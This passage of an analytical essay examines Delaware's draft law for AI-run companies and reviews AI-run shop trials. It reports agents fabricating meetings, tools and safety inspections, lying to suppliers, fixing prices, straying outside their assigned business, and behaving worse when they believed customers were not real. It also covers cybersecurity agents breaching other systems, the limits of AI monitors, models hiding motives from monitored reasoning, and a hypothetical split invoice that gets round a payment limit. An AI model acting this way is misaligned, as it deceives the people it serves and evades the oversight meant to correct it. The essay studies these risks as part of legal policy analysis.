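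A judge would probably try to protect an honest seller, but the presumption that outsiders know the filings makes this harder than it should be. If the software firm won, it could keep out-of-purpose deals that made money and cancel the ones that didn't. Here, cancelling would save Coldparts $60,000 at the seller's expense. Copying one sentence from the corporation statute into the bill would remove the doubt.

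The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, also points out that the duties to keep enough capital, log activity and disclose the test don't determine whether a particular contract binds the company. It says the bill binds the company only if the agent's compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority, but the June draft has no such rule.

### The exception that most summaries leave out

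A member normally isn't liable for an AIC's debts. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list three exceptions: failing to capitalize the company, using it for fraud, and using it to willfully violate the law. They don't mention that the member is also liable if it "caused or allowed" business that it knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose.

Fasken and *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a report by Philadelphia's public broadcaster WHYY, also omit this exception. Al Bayan's *لا بشر على كرسي المدير.. ديلاوير تختبر شركات يقودها الذكاء الاصطناعي بالكامل*, an Arabic article based on reporting by Ars Technica, does mention cases where the member knew the company was departing from its purposes. It's odd that the sponsors left the exception out, because it partly answers the complaint that owners would escape responsibility.

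The exception could apply to a member who didn't check the company's records. The member has access to all of them, so if Coldparts placed only thirty orders a day, a court might well decide that the software firm should have noticed the coffee machines. A court would find it harder to decide how much checking was reasonable for a company that made 50,000 trades a day.

A member could avoid most of this risk by writing a broad statement of purpose, or by amending the statement before the company tried anything new. The exception therefore gives careful members a reason to write the purpose as broadly as the Secretary of State will accept.

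The draft also doesn't specify what the member would be liable for. If Coldparts lost $60,000 on coffee machines and separately owed $2 million for faulty refrigerator parts, a court would have to decide whether the software firm owed the $60,000 or the whole $2.06 million. Recourse guaranties usually state whether the guarantor owes only the loss or all the debts, because the difference can be large.

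The capital rules might matter even more. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $250,000, and Coldparts meets the requirement with assets of $400,000 and debts of $100,000. Then one of its parts starts a fire, and the owner of the building wins $2 million in damages. Coldparts now needs more than $2.35 million in assets, so it is at least $1.95 million short.

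The draft requires the member to contribute enough to keep the company adequately capitalized, and it lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, this clause would let the owner of the burned building make the software firm put in the missing $1.95 million. That would leave very little of the liability shield, much as the promise to stay solvent nearly defeated the nonrecourse loan in the Cherryland case. But the draft also says that a member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. Until a court reconciles the two clauses, nobody can be confident about how much protection the shield offers.

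### The case for testing AICs

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail. If the United States doesn't give these companies a legal form, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They argue that a sandbox would let officials supervise the companies and shut them down if necessary, and would give lawmakers a record to learn from. Spotlight Delaware reports that supporters also want to see how autonomous businesses operate before writing permanent rules.

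Lawrence Cunningham, director of the University of Delaware's corporate governance center, told WHYY that Delaware would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies it registers. Griffith stresses that AICs wouldn't deal with the general public and that the law is a controlled trial.

Some supporters have also had to respond to concerns about AI agents escaping from test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, points out that those sandboxes were sealed computer systems, whereas Delaware's is a set of legal rules. He compares the two to a firewall and a fire code, and says nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is fair, but a fire code depends on inspectors who can tell whether the walls work. In a background paper obtained by WHYY, Norm Ai executives admit that AI agents' behavior "may not be fully predictable"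 in all situations.

The sandbox is voluntary, and applicants must identify themselves, prove they have enough money and accept supervision. Firms willing to do that are probably not the ones that would otherwise hide offshore, which weakens the argument about anonymous agents. Arbel and colleagues recognize this problem in their own proposal. They expect some agents and their customers to prefer anonymity, and they want the law eventually to require registration for AI agents that deal with the public.

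### The case against

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". An ordinary company with human managers can already use AI agents, and anyone those agents harm can sue the company. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wants to define who is liable and isn't trying to shield anyone. The draft does settle some questions that existing law leaves open, for example by presuming that an AI agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does. But lawmakers could adopt that presumption for every company that uses AI agents, without creating a new kind of company.

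Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might cause. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox but thinks the proposal gives little assurance that they would. His criticism exposes a weakness in the purpose rules, which require a company to describe its business but leave the committee to decide whether that business is too dangerous for an AI agent to run.

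Fasken lists further objections. Human managers may have a conscience, and the threat of losing their job, reputation or freedom deters them, but none of this clearly applies to software. Some critics also want to ban these companies from other industries besides banking, set higher capital requirements for riskier businesses, and require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. Insurance would help people whom a statement of purpose can't protect, such as a bystander injured by a company doing exactly the business it had described.

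State Representative Frank Burns expects the shield to encourage riskier AI models. He is also skeptical of the safeguards because much of the drafting came before this year's security breaches became public. Burns sees the AIC as a way for Delaware to earn more from company registrations. According to Fasken, company fees and taxes bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for that business. The AIC itself would raise little at first, since a thousand of them at $1,000 a year each would pay $1 million. A more plausible financial motive is to make Delaware the usual home for such companies before another state takes that role.

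On October 26, 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer with concerns that the proposal could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by November 9. Meyer noted that the letter came days before an election and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

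The concern about capture has some basis. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies and would run the sandbox or choose who did. She announced the proposal jointly with Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, and Nay isn't on the subcommittee. But the Department of State declined to answer WHYY's questions about its agreements with Norm Ai, so outsiders can't easily judge how much influence the company has had.

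Both sides have argued mainly about who pays when an AIC causes harm, and much less about whether it would keep to its stated business. Delaware still has time to reconsider both questions. Griffith said in late October that the wider AI Commission had questions about the draft and hadn't yet sent it to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the draft, and still linked to the June text. The legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

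## Do AI agents keep to the business they are given?

Nobody has yet run a company of the kind Delaware's draft describes, with a stated purpose and a signed record of what its AI agent does. But since 2025, AI agents with a stated task have run several small shops and vending machines. They mostly stuck to selling things, though they often did it badly. A few tried to go into another business, and many made false statements to customers, suppliers or their supervisors.

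Most of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see where they fail. It ran the best-known trial with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What the agents had to do

In *Vending-Bench*, Andon's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), gave each of nine AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The one person who tried it turned $500 into $844. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with far more than that on average, but it sold nothing in one of its five runs.

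The next trial used a real shop, made up of a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" from wholesalers, and said it could also sell more unusual items (*Project Vend*). Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase with newer models, better tools and extra machines in New York and London.

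Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. One agent in the report trades as "Vendings and Stuff", which is also the name of Claudius's shop, so the two companies' reports probably describe some of the same events.

In April 2026, Andon opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose to open what Andon Market's website calls "a curated boutique for slow living", with books, candles and art prints. The parameters would also have allowed a shoe shop, so it would have been hard for Luna to stray from its assigned business. Andon also gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business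 Boomed* (2026) describes a promising start after only two weeks.

Andon's newer simulation covers a year and adds dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in it. Claude Opus 5 later set a record.

| Trial | Model | Length | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (simulated) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine | Up to 2,000 messages a run | $500 became $2,218 on average, including stock |
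| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | A loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon's office machines | Six models | Up to August 2025 | Over $14,000 of sales, no meaningful profit |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Open since April 2026 | Sales but no profit by August |
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated) | Claude Opus 5 | One simulated year | $11,182 at the end, on average |

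Some trade reports, including one in Vending Times, say the $11,182 came from a contest between Opus 5 and two other models. The Japanese site TechFeed explains that Opus 5 earned it in the solo test and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest.

None of these businesses had a purpose clause. Suppose each had been a company that could only buy goods and sell them to the public from its own machine or shop, and do anything incidental to that. The clause would have forbidden few of the things that went wrong:

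| What the agent did | Would the clause forbid it? | Would the accounts show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | No | Yes, if they recorded the cost |
| Ignored a very profitable order | No | No |
| Tried to license algorithms from a university | Yes | Not before any money moved |
| Agreed to bet on the price of onions | Probably | Not until the bet came due |
| Offered to supply rival operators | Yes | Only once it made sales |
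| Fixed prices with rivals | No | They would show the prices but not the agreement |
| Made up a safety inspection | No | No |

### Bad business within the purpose

Claudius sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, for less than it paid for them. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

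One of Andon's agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4, made much bigger mistakes. During a "happy hour" it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had taken orders that would cost $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. It cancelled orders only after someone questioned whether the happy hour was financially viable and the agent asked Andon for guidance.

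*When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (Resident, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles and forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day. Luna also wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Andon had to ask Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out. If an agent can forget a policy it wrote, it could presumably forget a purpose clause written by someone else.

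A purpose clause also can't make an agent do its job. In the Vending-Bench run with no sales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated stock that hadn't arrived as delivered, so it couldn't fill the machine. It declared the business closed, then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The company had stopped operating without starting a different business.

### Activity outside the purpose

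In the clearest case of an agent leaving its business, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked one of Andon's agents to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that described its vending business as "a B2B services company" and asked about licensing terms. The email never went out because a person at Andon reviewed it first. If it had gone out, the accounts would have shown no sign of the new activity until the agent paid for a licence.

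The onion contract is a less clear case. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to lock in a January price for a large amount of onions. Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would have bought the onions himself, and the two sides would have settled the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If the market price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed him $60. A shop that sells food may need to buy onions in advance, but this shop would never have received any. The contract would also have broken a 1958 US law against onion futures, as another employee told the agents before they went ahead.

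When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A purpose clause would allow this hire because guarding stock is incidental to running a shop, but the ban on employees that many SPEs have would prevent it. Other mistakes affected who was in charge. One of Andon's agents created its own board of directors and appointed a customer as chairman, and Claudius announced that an Anthropic employee had been elected chief executive.

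The agents' departures from their assigned business looked most like ordinary trade in the later simulations. Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. In a real company, once such sales began, a creditor could have spotted the departure by comparing the sales ledger with the purpose clause.

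In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorized scope during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Those agents weren't running businesses, but they did much more harm than anything that happened in the shops.

### False statements and records

For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. A bookkeeper would have noticed the missing money, but would have had more trouble catching Claudius's claim that it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, because no money was involved. Claudius also said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver products. When employees questioned this, it wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened.

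These notes matter because the Delaware draft relies on the AI manager to document what the company does. A signature can show which agent wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the meeting happened.

Andon found similar fabrications in its own machines. An agent built on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, gave the tool's name and inputs when pressed, and never corrected the claim. An agent built on a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, claimed that a four-person team set its prices and that someone regularly audited the process, then made up the four people's names. When asked for the latest safety inspection, an agent on the same model gave a date, findings and a link to a document that didn't exist.

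In the last two cases, the agent's written reasoning showed that it didn't have the information it was about to give. Someone could have caught these lies by reading the reasoning, but not from the inspection record alone. Andon Labs warns that a more capable model might learn to keep its real motives out of reasoning it knows people monitor.

Andon also uses other AI models to watch the agents as they work. To save money, these monitors see only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often can't check whether an agent is telling the truth. Andon therefore has another model review the longer history afterwards, but by then the agent may already have misled a customer.

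### What changed with newer models

By August 2025, nearly every deception Andon had found involved an agent inventing something to please a customer. In the 2026 simulations, newer models also lied to make money.

Opus 4.6 worked with competitors to raise the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned much less, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Its successor, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse than Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

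In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered an agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". An agent that reasons like this could also rationalize a new line of business as incidental to the old one.

Opus 5 also invented better offers from rival suppliers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. In the contest it broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The tests were different, so both findings could be true, but the contest is probably a better guide to how Opus 5 would run a business because it involved running one.

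These results are limited because Andon used few runs and Fable 5 sometimes justified its behaviour by pointing out that the customers weren't real. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that a simulation doesn't prove that a model would do the same in a live business. Still, an agent that behaves well only when it thinks real people are involved could misbehave in a live business if it mistook it for a simulation.

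Misconduct doesn't seem to have been necessary for success. Fable 5, the only model in its contest to propose price-fixing, finished behind GPT-5.5, which always refused, and Opus 4.8. Benchmark scores don't reveal this kind of behaviour because tests of AI sellers mainly measure how much money the business makes (*AutoVend*, 2026). An agent that profits by leaving its assigned business gets a higher score.

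### Procedures and a second agent

Claudius did much better in its second phase. Anthropic made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers this one of the most useful changes. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it's impossible to say how much each change helped.

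Anthropic also added an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also reduced revenue. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money despite Cash's management.

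Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which is probably why it supported the onion contract. The two agents spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which made only custom merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which left Claudius to focus on food and drink.

People stopped the worst mistakes. Somebody copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to approve each purchase. Anthropic likewise denied Claudius access to the payment system so that it had to ask a human before buying anything.

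### How far a small shop can stand for a larger organization

Anthropic is the only source for most of the Project Vend figures, and it was testing its own product. Andon designed the benchmarks, ran the shops and published most of the other results. Epoch AI takes its scores from Andon's leaderboard, so it hasn't measured them independently.

Outsiders have tested parts of this evidence. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick Claudius, and that they talked it into giving away its entire inventory. It also summarizes a September visit by SFGate, a local news site, which found Andon Market without customers and losing money fast. Such losses are plausible for a new boutique whose rent alone is $90,000 a year, based on the monthly figure in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar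 Store* (2026).

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon. If he is right, the published stories may exaggerate how often agents fail, because a $1 Cybertruck attracts more attention than a week of correct orders. But Andon also has an interest in making agents look more capable than they are. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses without a single human decision-maker, yet Andon signed Luna's lease, helped with permits, employs the staff and carried out the dismissal.

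The office shops were harder to run than most companies in one respect, because people tried to trick the agents several times a day at each location. But a larger organization has more money to lose, has more contracts to track and faces better-prepared fraudsters. None of the agents worked under a binding purpose limit or faced a penalty for breaking one, so the trials can't show whether an agent would respect such a limit.

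They also had far more supervision than a larger company could easily provide. Andon could check almost every customer conversation by hand because it had only seven machines. With thousands of customers, it would have had to rely mainly on the accounts and AI monitors, which would probably have missed the invented safety inspection.

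## Could an AI-run organization be limited in the same way?

The agents in the shop trials had a task but no binding limit, and no lender stood to lose money if they strayed from it. An SPE has both a binding limit and such lenders, so the same arrangement might keep an AI-run company to its business.

Few authors have proposed limiting AI-run organizations this way. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that AI systems work through operating companies, each with a binding purpose and each under a holding company that people control. The holding company would carry the ultimate liability, and people could reverse the arrangement. A pilot with EU limited companies is still in development. Brensing also describes a 2025 proposal by Okuno and Okuno for a series LLC, a company divided into compartments with separate assets and debts. A master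 company would administer the AI model, and each use of the model would have its own compartment and operating agreement.

Both proposals give each purpose its own legal entity. But a separate entity with a stated purpose is only part of what makes an SPE work. The record of SPEs suggests that their limits hold best under six conditions:

- The entity performs a few kinds of act that an outsider can recognize.
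- Its assets are in known accounts or places.
- Nobody inside it has much to decide.
- An outsider has money at stake and a right to object.
- The owner can't change the purpose alone.
- A breach costs somebody who will act to avoid the cost.

These conditions are an inference from how SPEs have fared, and nobody seems to have published them as a test for AI-run companies. Most of the arguments below about AI are also inferences.

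### Recognizable acts and known accounts

An owner can limit an AI agent to very few actions. In the background paper that WHYY obtained, Norm Ai's executives list limits on an agent's tools and data among the ways to restrain it. An agent whose only tools draft leases and pay ten listed contractors can't buy a truck, even if it concludes that it should. A purpose clause is weaker, because a human manager can break it by signing a contract.

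But most businesses need more tools than that. Once an agent has an email account, it can make offers, hire people and promise discounts. It can also act faster than anyone can check. A lender could look through twenty payments a month from Dock Road, the warehouse company, but not through 50,000 trades a day. Software could check all 50,000 against a list of approved payees, but it would approve a payment to a listed roofer for a roof that didn't need repairing.

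Known accounts are easier to arrange. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the scholars who proposed the A-corp argue that an agent needs capital and computing power to do anything, so a court that can seize them has some leverage over it. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, also think agents would need assets in their own names for courts to seize. If tenants pay rent into an account the bank controls, the bank has the same protection whether a person or a program manages the building.

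An agent might open another account or hold cryptocurrency, but a more common problem is that a promise doesn't appear in any account until it falls due. SPEs with human managers have this problem too, which is why their debt limits cover guarantees as well as loans. An AI-run company could probably meet this condition about as well as an SPE does, at least if its income comes from a few regular payers.

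### How much the agent decides

Gorton and Souleles explain that a sponsor keeps control of business decisions and puts the financing in SPEs, which can't make business decisions. The owner of an AI-run company does nearly the opposite, because the point of the company is to hand those decisions to the agent.

The best argument for an AI manager is that a lender could test its judgment before lending. The lender could give the AI thousands of imaginary leases and see which ones it accepted, which would be impractical with a human manager. The lender could then limit the AI to the decisions it handled well.

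This would be useful, but it wouldn't make the agent passive. An agent can behave differently once the test is over, and one model in the simulations excused its conduct on the grounds that the customers weren't real. If the bank gave the agent a fixed rule for every decision, an ordinary program could do the job more cheaply. Passivity is therefore the hardest of the six conditions for an AI-run company to meet without losing the reason for having one.

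### Outsiders and the power to change the purpose

A bank that lent $13 million to an AI-run company would have as much reason to watch it as any other lender. The bank could ask for the same consent rights and for a record of everything the agent did, which few human developers could provide.

However, many AI-run companies might not need to borrow. A company that sells market research, for example, may own almost nothing and collect $40 from each customer in advance. None of those customers would pay a lawyer to read its purpose clause. The law could instead rely on a regulator, like the one in Oregon that insisted on ring-fencing Portland General Electric. Compulsory insurance might also work. An insurer with $5 million at risk would want to know what business it was covering, and could cancel the policy if the business changed. But it would care more about claims than about the company's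 purpose, so it might ignore a venture that was unauthorized but safe.

Running a company with AI doesn't make it harder to stop the owner from changing its purpose unilaterally, because a lender can still require its consent to any change, as Dock Road's bank does. But an AI-run company has two sets of instructions, one in its legal documents and one given to the AI agent. Public Citizen's consumer law blog carries a description of an SPE as an entity that its creator controls through preset instructions in the documents rather than through share ownership. Even if a bank locked an AI-run company's documents, the owner could rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute.

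So the bank's consent would have to cover the agent's instructions too. It can't sensibly cover every software update, because the bank would either delay security fixes or approve them without reading them. A workable compromise might be to require consent for changes to the agent's goals and spending powers, but only notice when the model changes.

Another answer is to have no owner who could make the change. A guide from the legal publisher Chambers recommends the Cayman foundation company as a legal body for an AI agent, partly because it doesn't need shareholders. Such a company resembles an orphan SPE, whose shares a trustee holds for charity. But an orphan SPE still has directors, a trustee and noteholders who can act if something goes wrong. Google DeepMind researchers cited by Brensing use "orphan AI" for a system whose principal has disappeared, which they treat as a problem.

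### A penalty that someone will act to avoid

Penalties on SPEs work because a sponsor or guarantor expects to pay for a breach, so they can work even when the manager is a program that doesn't fear bankruptcy or prison. If Dock Road's developer would owe the bank a $3 million shortfall after a serious breach, he has a strong reason to restrict whoever manages the warehouse, including an AI agent.

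An owner who gives a guaranty may have limited control over whether he becomes liable. In the Cherryland case, the guarantor became liable for an insolvency that he could only partly prevent. The owner of an unpredictable agent would be in a similar position. He could switch the agent off, but he might not foresee the contract that made this necessary. A guaranty would still ensure that somebody paid, but it would work more as insurance than as a deterrent.

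That is still useful, and it should make owners more cautious about which businesses they give to agents. It would be less useful if the guarantor were another company with no money, so the penalty has to fall on somebody who can both pay it and limit what the agent does.

### The Delaware draft compared with an SPE

The draft in the Delaware House of Representatives gives an AIC some of the features of an SPE:

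| Feature | Typical SPE | AIC under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One activity, often one named asset | Any lawful business except banking, in reasonable detail |
| Amendment | Lender or investors must consent | The member can amend the purpose alone |
| Debt | A cap, with narrow exceptions | No cap, but assets must exceed debts by a set amount |
| Independent veto | An independent director must approve a bankruptcy filing | None |
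| Monitoring | Payment reports, certificates and audits, sometimes a lender-controlled account | A signed record of each action, open to the administrator |
| Sanction | Default, foreclosure, a guarantor's liability | Suspension, dissolution, the member's liability |

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough", but said he didn't think a company would do that in the real world. A lender to an SPE would want such an activity excluded in writing.

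The draft lacks separateness covenants, a debt cap and an independent director. The public certificate may contain only six items, so the company couldn't put the covenants there. A lender could still write them into the loan agreement, along with a promise not to amend the company's purpose. Anyone dealing with the company without a loan agreement would not have this protection.

The biggest gap is that an AIC would not survive the bankruptcy of its owner, the developer, which is the main reason for using an SPE. Under the draft, a member that enters bankruptcy automatically stops being the member, and an AIC with no member dissolves. SPE agreements usually name a special member to step in when this happens, but the draft has no equivalent. A bankruptcy court might refuse to enforce the rule that removes the member, but a lender would be unwise to count on that.

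The member can also dissolve an AIC whenever it chooses, and a single owner holds all of the AIC. The old American accounting rule for "qualifying" SPEs restricted the sponsor much more. Gorton and Souleles explain that the sponsor had to be unable to dissolve such an SPE alone, and that unrelated parties had to hold at least 10% of its value.

However, the draft adds protections that few SPEs have, including a creditor's right to go to court over a breach of purpose alone and an official's power to suspend the company. Applicants must also swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent, an oath that probably has no equivalent for an SPE's managers.

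The capital rules are another addition, but they fit badly with ordinary SPE lending. If Dock Road were an AIC and the Secretary of State set the minimum at $250,000, the company would have to hold at least that much in cash or similar assets. Cash in a pledged or restricted account wouldn't count, and rent in a lender-controlled account is normally both pledged and restricted. The company would therefore need $250,000 outside the bank's control, where the agent could spend it.

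If the warehouse's value then fell to $10 million, Dock Road would be about $3 million short of the required capital, even counting that cash. The developer might have to make up the difference, which few developers would accept on a loan that was supposed to be nonrecourse.

### An AI agent takes over the warehouse

Suppose Dock Road stays an ordinary LLC and the developer replaces its human property manager with an AI agent. The bank keeps its consent rights, and the independent manager stays. The bank also adds limits, invented here for illustration. The bank must approve any rent cut of 10% or more, and its payment system will release money only to approved payees, up to $50,000 at a time.

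The tenant asks for a rent cut and threatens to leave. The cut would be $117,000 a year, which is 9% of the $1.3 million Dock Road earns annually after running costs, and would total $585,000 over a five-year lease. If the tenant left, the agent expects that six empty months and a letting fee would cost about $750,000 before a new tenant paid the old rent. The cut is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the tenant would otherwise leave is above 78%. The agent decides that the chance is higher than that and signs.

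No check stops the rent cut beforehand, because the cut is below the bank's threshold (if the bank measures it against income). The bank sees the lower rent when the next payment arrives. Dock Road can still pay its $780,000 in interest and have $403,000 left over, instead of $520,000, so the bank has no reason to investigate. If the tenant was bluffing, nobody will find out. This is a realistic worry, because the shop agents readily gave discounts to customers who pressed them.

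The agent could also agree to another 9% cut a year later, which would take the total to about 17%. The bank could prevent this by adding successive cuts together, but it can't write a threshold that detects a bluff.

Next, a storm tears open the roof on a Saturday night. An approved roofer offers to fix it at once for $90,000, but the payment system rejects the bill within seconds because it is above the $50,000 limit. The limit has worked as designed, but the result is bad because rain could ruin $300,000 of the tenant's stock by Monday.

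The agent might ask the roofer to send two invoices for $45,000 each. That would save the stock, but it would also teach the agent how to get around the limit. A better rule would allow emergency repairs of up to $150,000 if an independent engineer confirms the damage. The engineer would catch an invented leak, which matters because some shop agents invented inspections. But she might not know that another roofer would have charged $60,000, and someone would have to pay her to be on call at night and on weekends.

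A month later, a furniture importer that stored goods with the tenant goes out of business. Its liquidator offers the furniture to Dock Road for $200,000, and the agent expects to resell it for $260,000. Trading in furniture is outside the purpose clause. The payment system would stop the purchase, since the liquidator isn't an approved payee and the price is over the system's limit.

However, a check on payments would come too late if the agent had already agreed to the deal by email. A contract outside an ordinary Delaware company's purpose is normally still valid, so Dock Road could owe the liquidator damages even though no money had moved.

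*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes an earlier check. In Norm Ai's compliance model, specialists encode a company's limits, a supervisory AI compares each of the agent's actions with them, and an attorney reviews the important deals. This would probably catch an email offering $200,000 for furniture, but it could miss one that called the furniture "fittings for the warehouse". The newsletter warns that if the supervisory layer fails unnoticed, the company would probably be bound by a deal with a counterparty who didn't know about the limit.

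Finally, the agent proposes changing the purpose clause to allow trading in any goods stored at the warehouse. It forecasts an extra $300,000 of profit a year, and the developer likes the idea. The change needs the bank's consent, so this check applies before the change takes effect.

The bank would still receive only its interest if the trading went well, but could lose money if it went badly. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a dangerous product costs the bank $3 million. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, so the bank might ask for another half a percentage point of interest, or $65,000. More likely it would refuse, because the 2% is a guess and the agent supplied most of the figures behind it. An agent can also write a new proposal every day at almost no cost, and the bank's loan officer can't read each one carefully.

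If Dock Road were an AIC, the developer could file the change that evening without anyone's approval. The bank would have to rely on a promise in its loan agreement. The sandbox administrator could also intervene if the trading fell outside the approved application, but its strongest remedy, dissolving the company, would end the warehouse business as well. Fasken asks what would happen to an AIC's contracts after a shutdown. The draft requires applicants to plan for this, but a bank with a ten-year mortgage might suffer more from the shutdown than from a small amount of furniture trading.

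### If the owner wants judgment

The warehouse example points to the main objection to the SPE model. The limits worked best for payments and amendments, and worst for judging whether to believe the tenant. Yet a developer who only wanted to pay bills and collect rent wouldn't need an advanced AI agent. The agent is valuable because it can negotiate with the tenant, and an SPE's limits don't make it negotiate well.

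Delaware's plans strengthen the objection. According to Delaware Public Media, members of the subcommittee behind the draft want to admit participants that will help Delawareans, and they named fintech, education and healthcare. An AI tutor and a medical scheduling agent each have a clear purpose, but most of the harm they could do would come from work that fits that purpose.

One reply is to divide the work among many narrow entities, roughly as Okuno and Okuno's compartments would. Dock Road could use one company to collect rent, another to pay approved bills and a third to negotiate leases. The collecting and paying companies would closely resemble traditional SPEs. An outsider could check nearly everything they did by comparing invoices, leases and bank statements.

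The leasing company would still have to decide whether the tenant was bluffing, but it would have no access to the cash. A tenant who tricked the company's agent could affect one lease but couldn't empty the bank account. For a similar reason, businesses already have different people order goods and pay for them.

But somebody still has to coordinate the parts. If Dock Road can't afford both a new roof and a rent cut, neither the paying company nor the leasing company has the authority to choose between them. The choice goes to a person or to another AI agent with much broader discretion. Sponsors make such decisions for SPEs, and the human owner could do the same, but would then have to do more of the work.

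Splitting can also be expensive. At the minimum capital assumed above, ten AICs would together need $2.5 million in cash or similar assets, plus $10,000 a year in tax. One ordinary company could own all ten, though the draft doesn't let one AIC own another. If the same model ran every company, they might all make the same mistake, as Claudius and its supervisor nearly did with the onion contract. A group of thinly funded companies could also leave an injured outsider with little to collect, even if each kept to its purpose.

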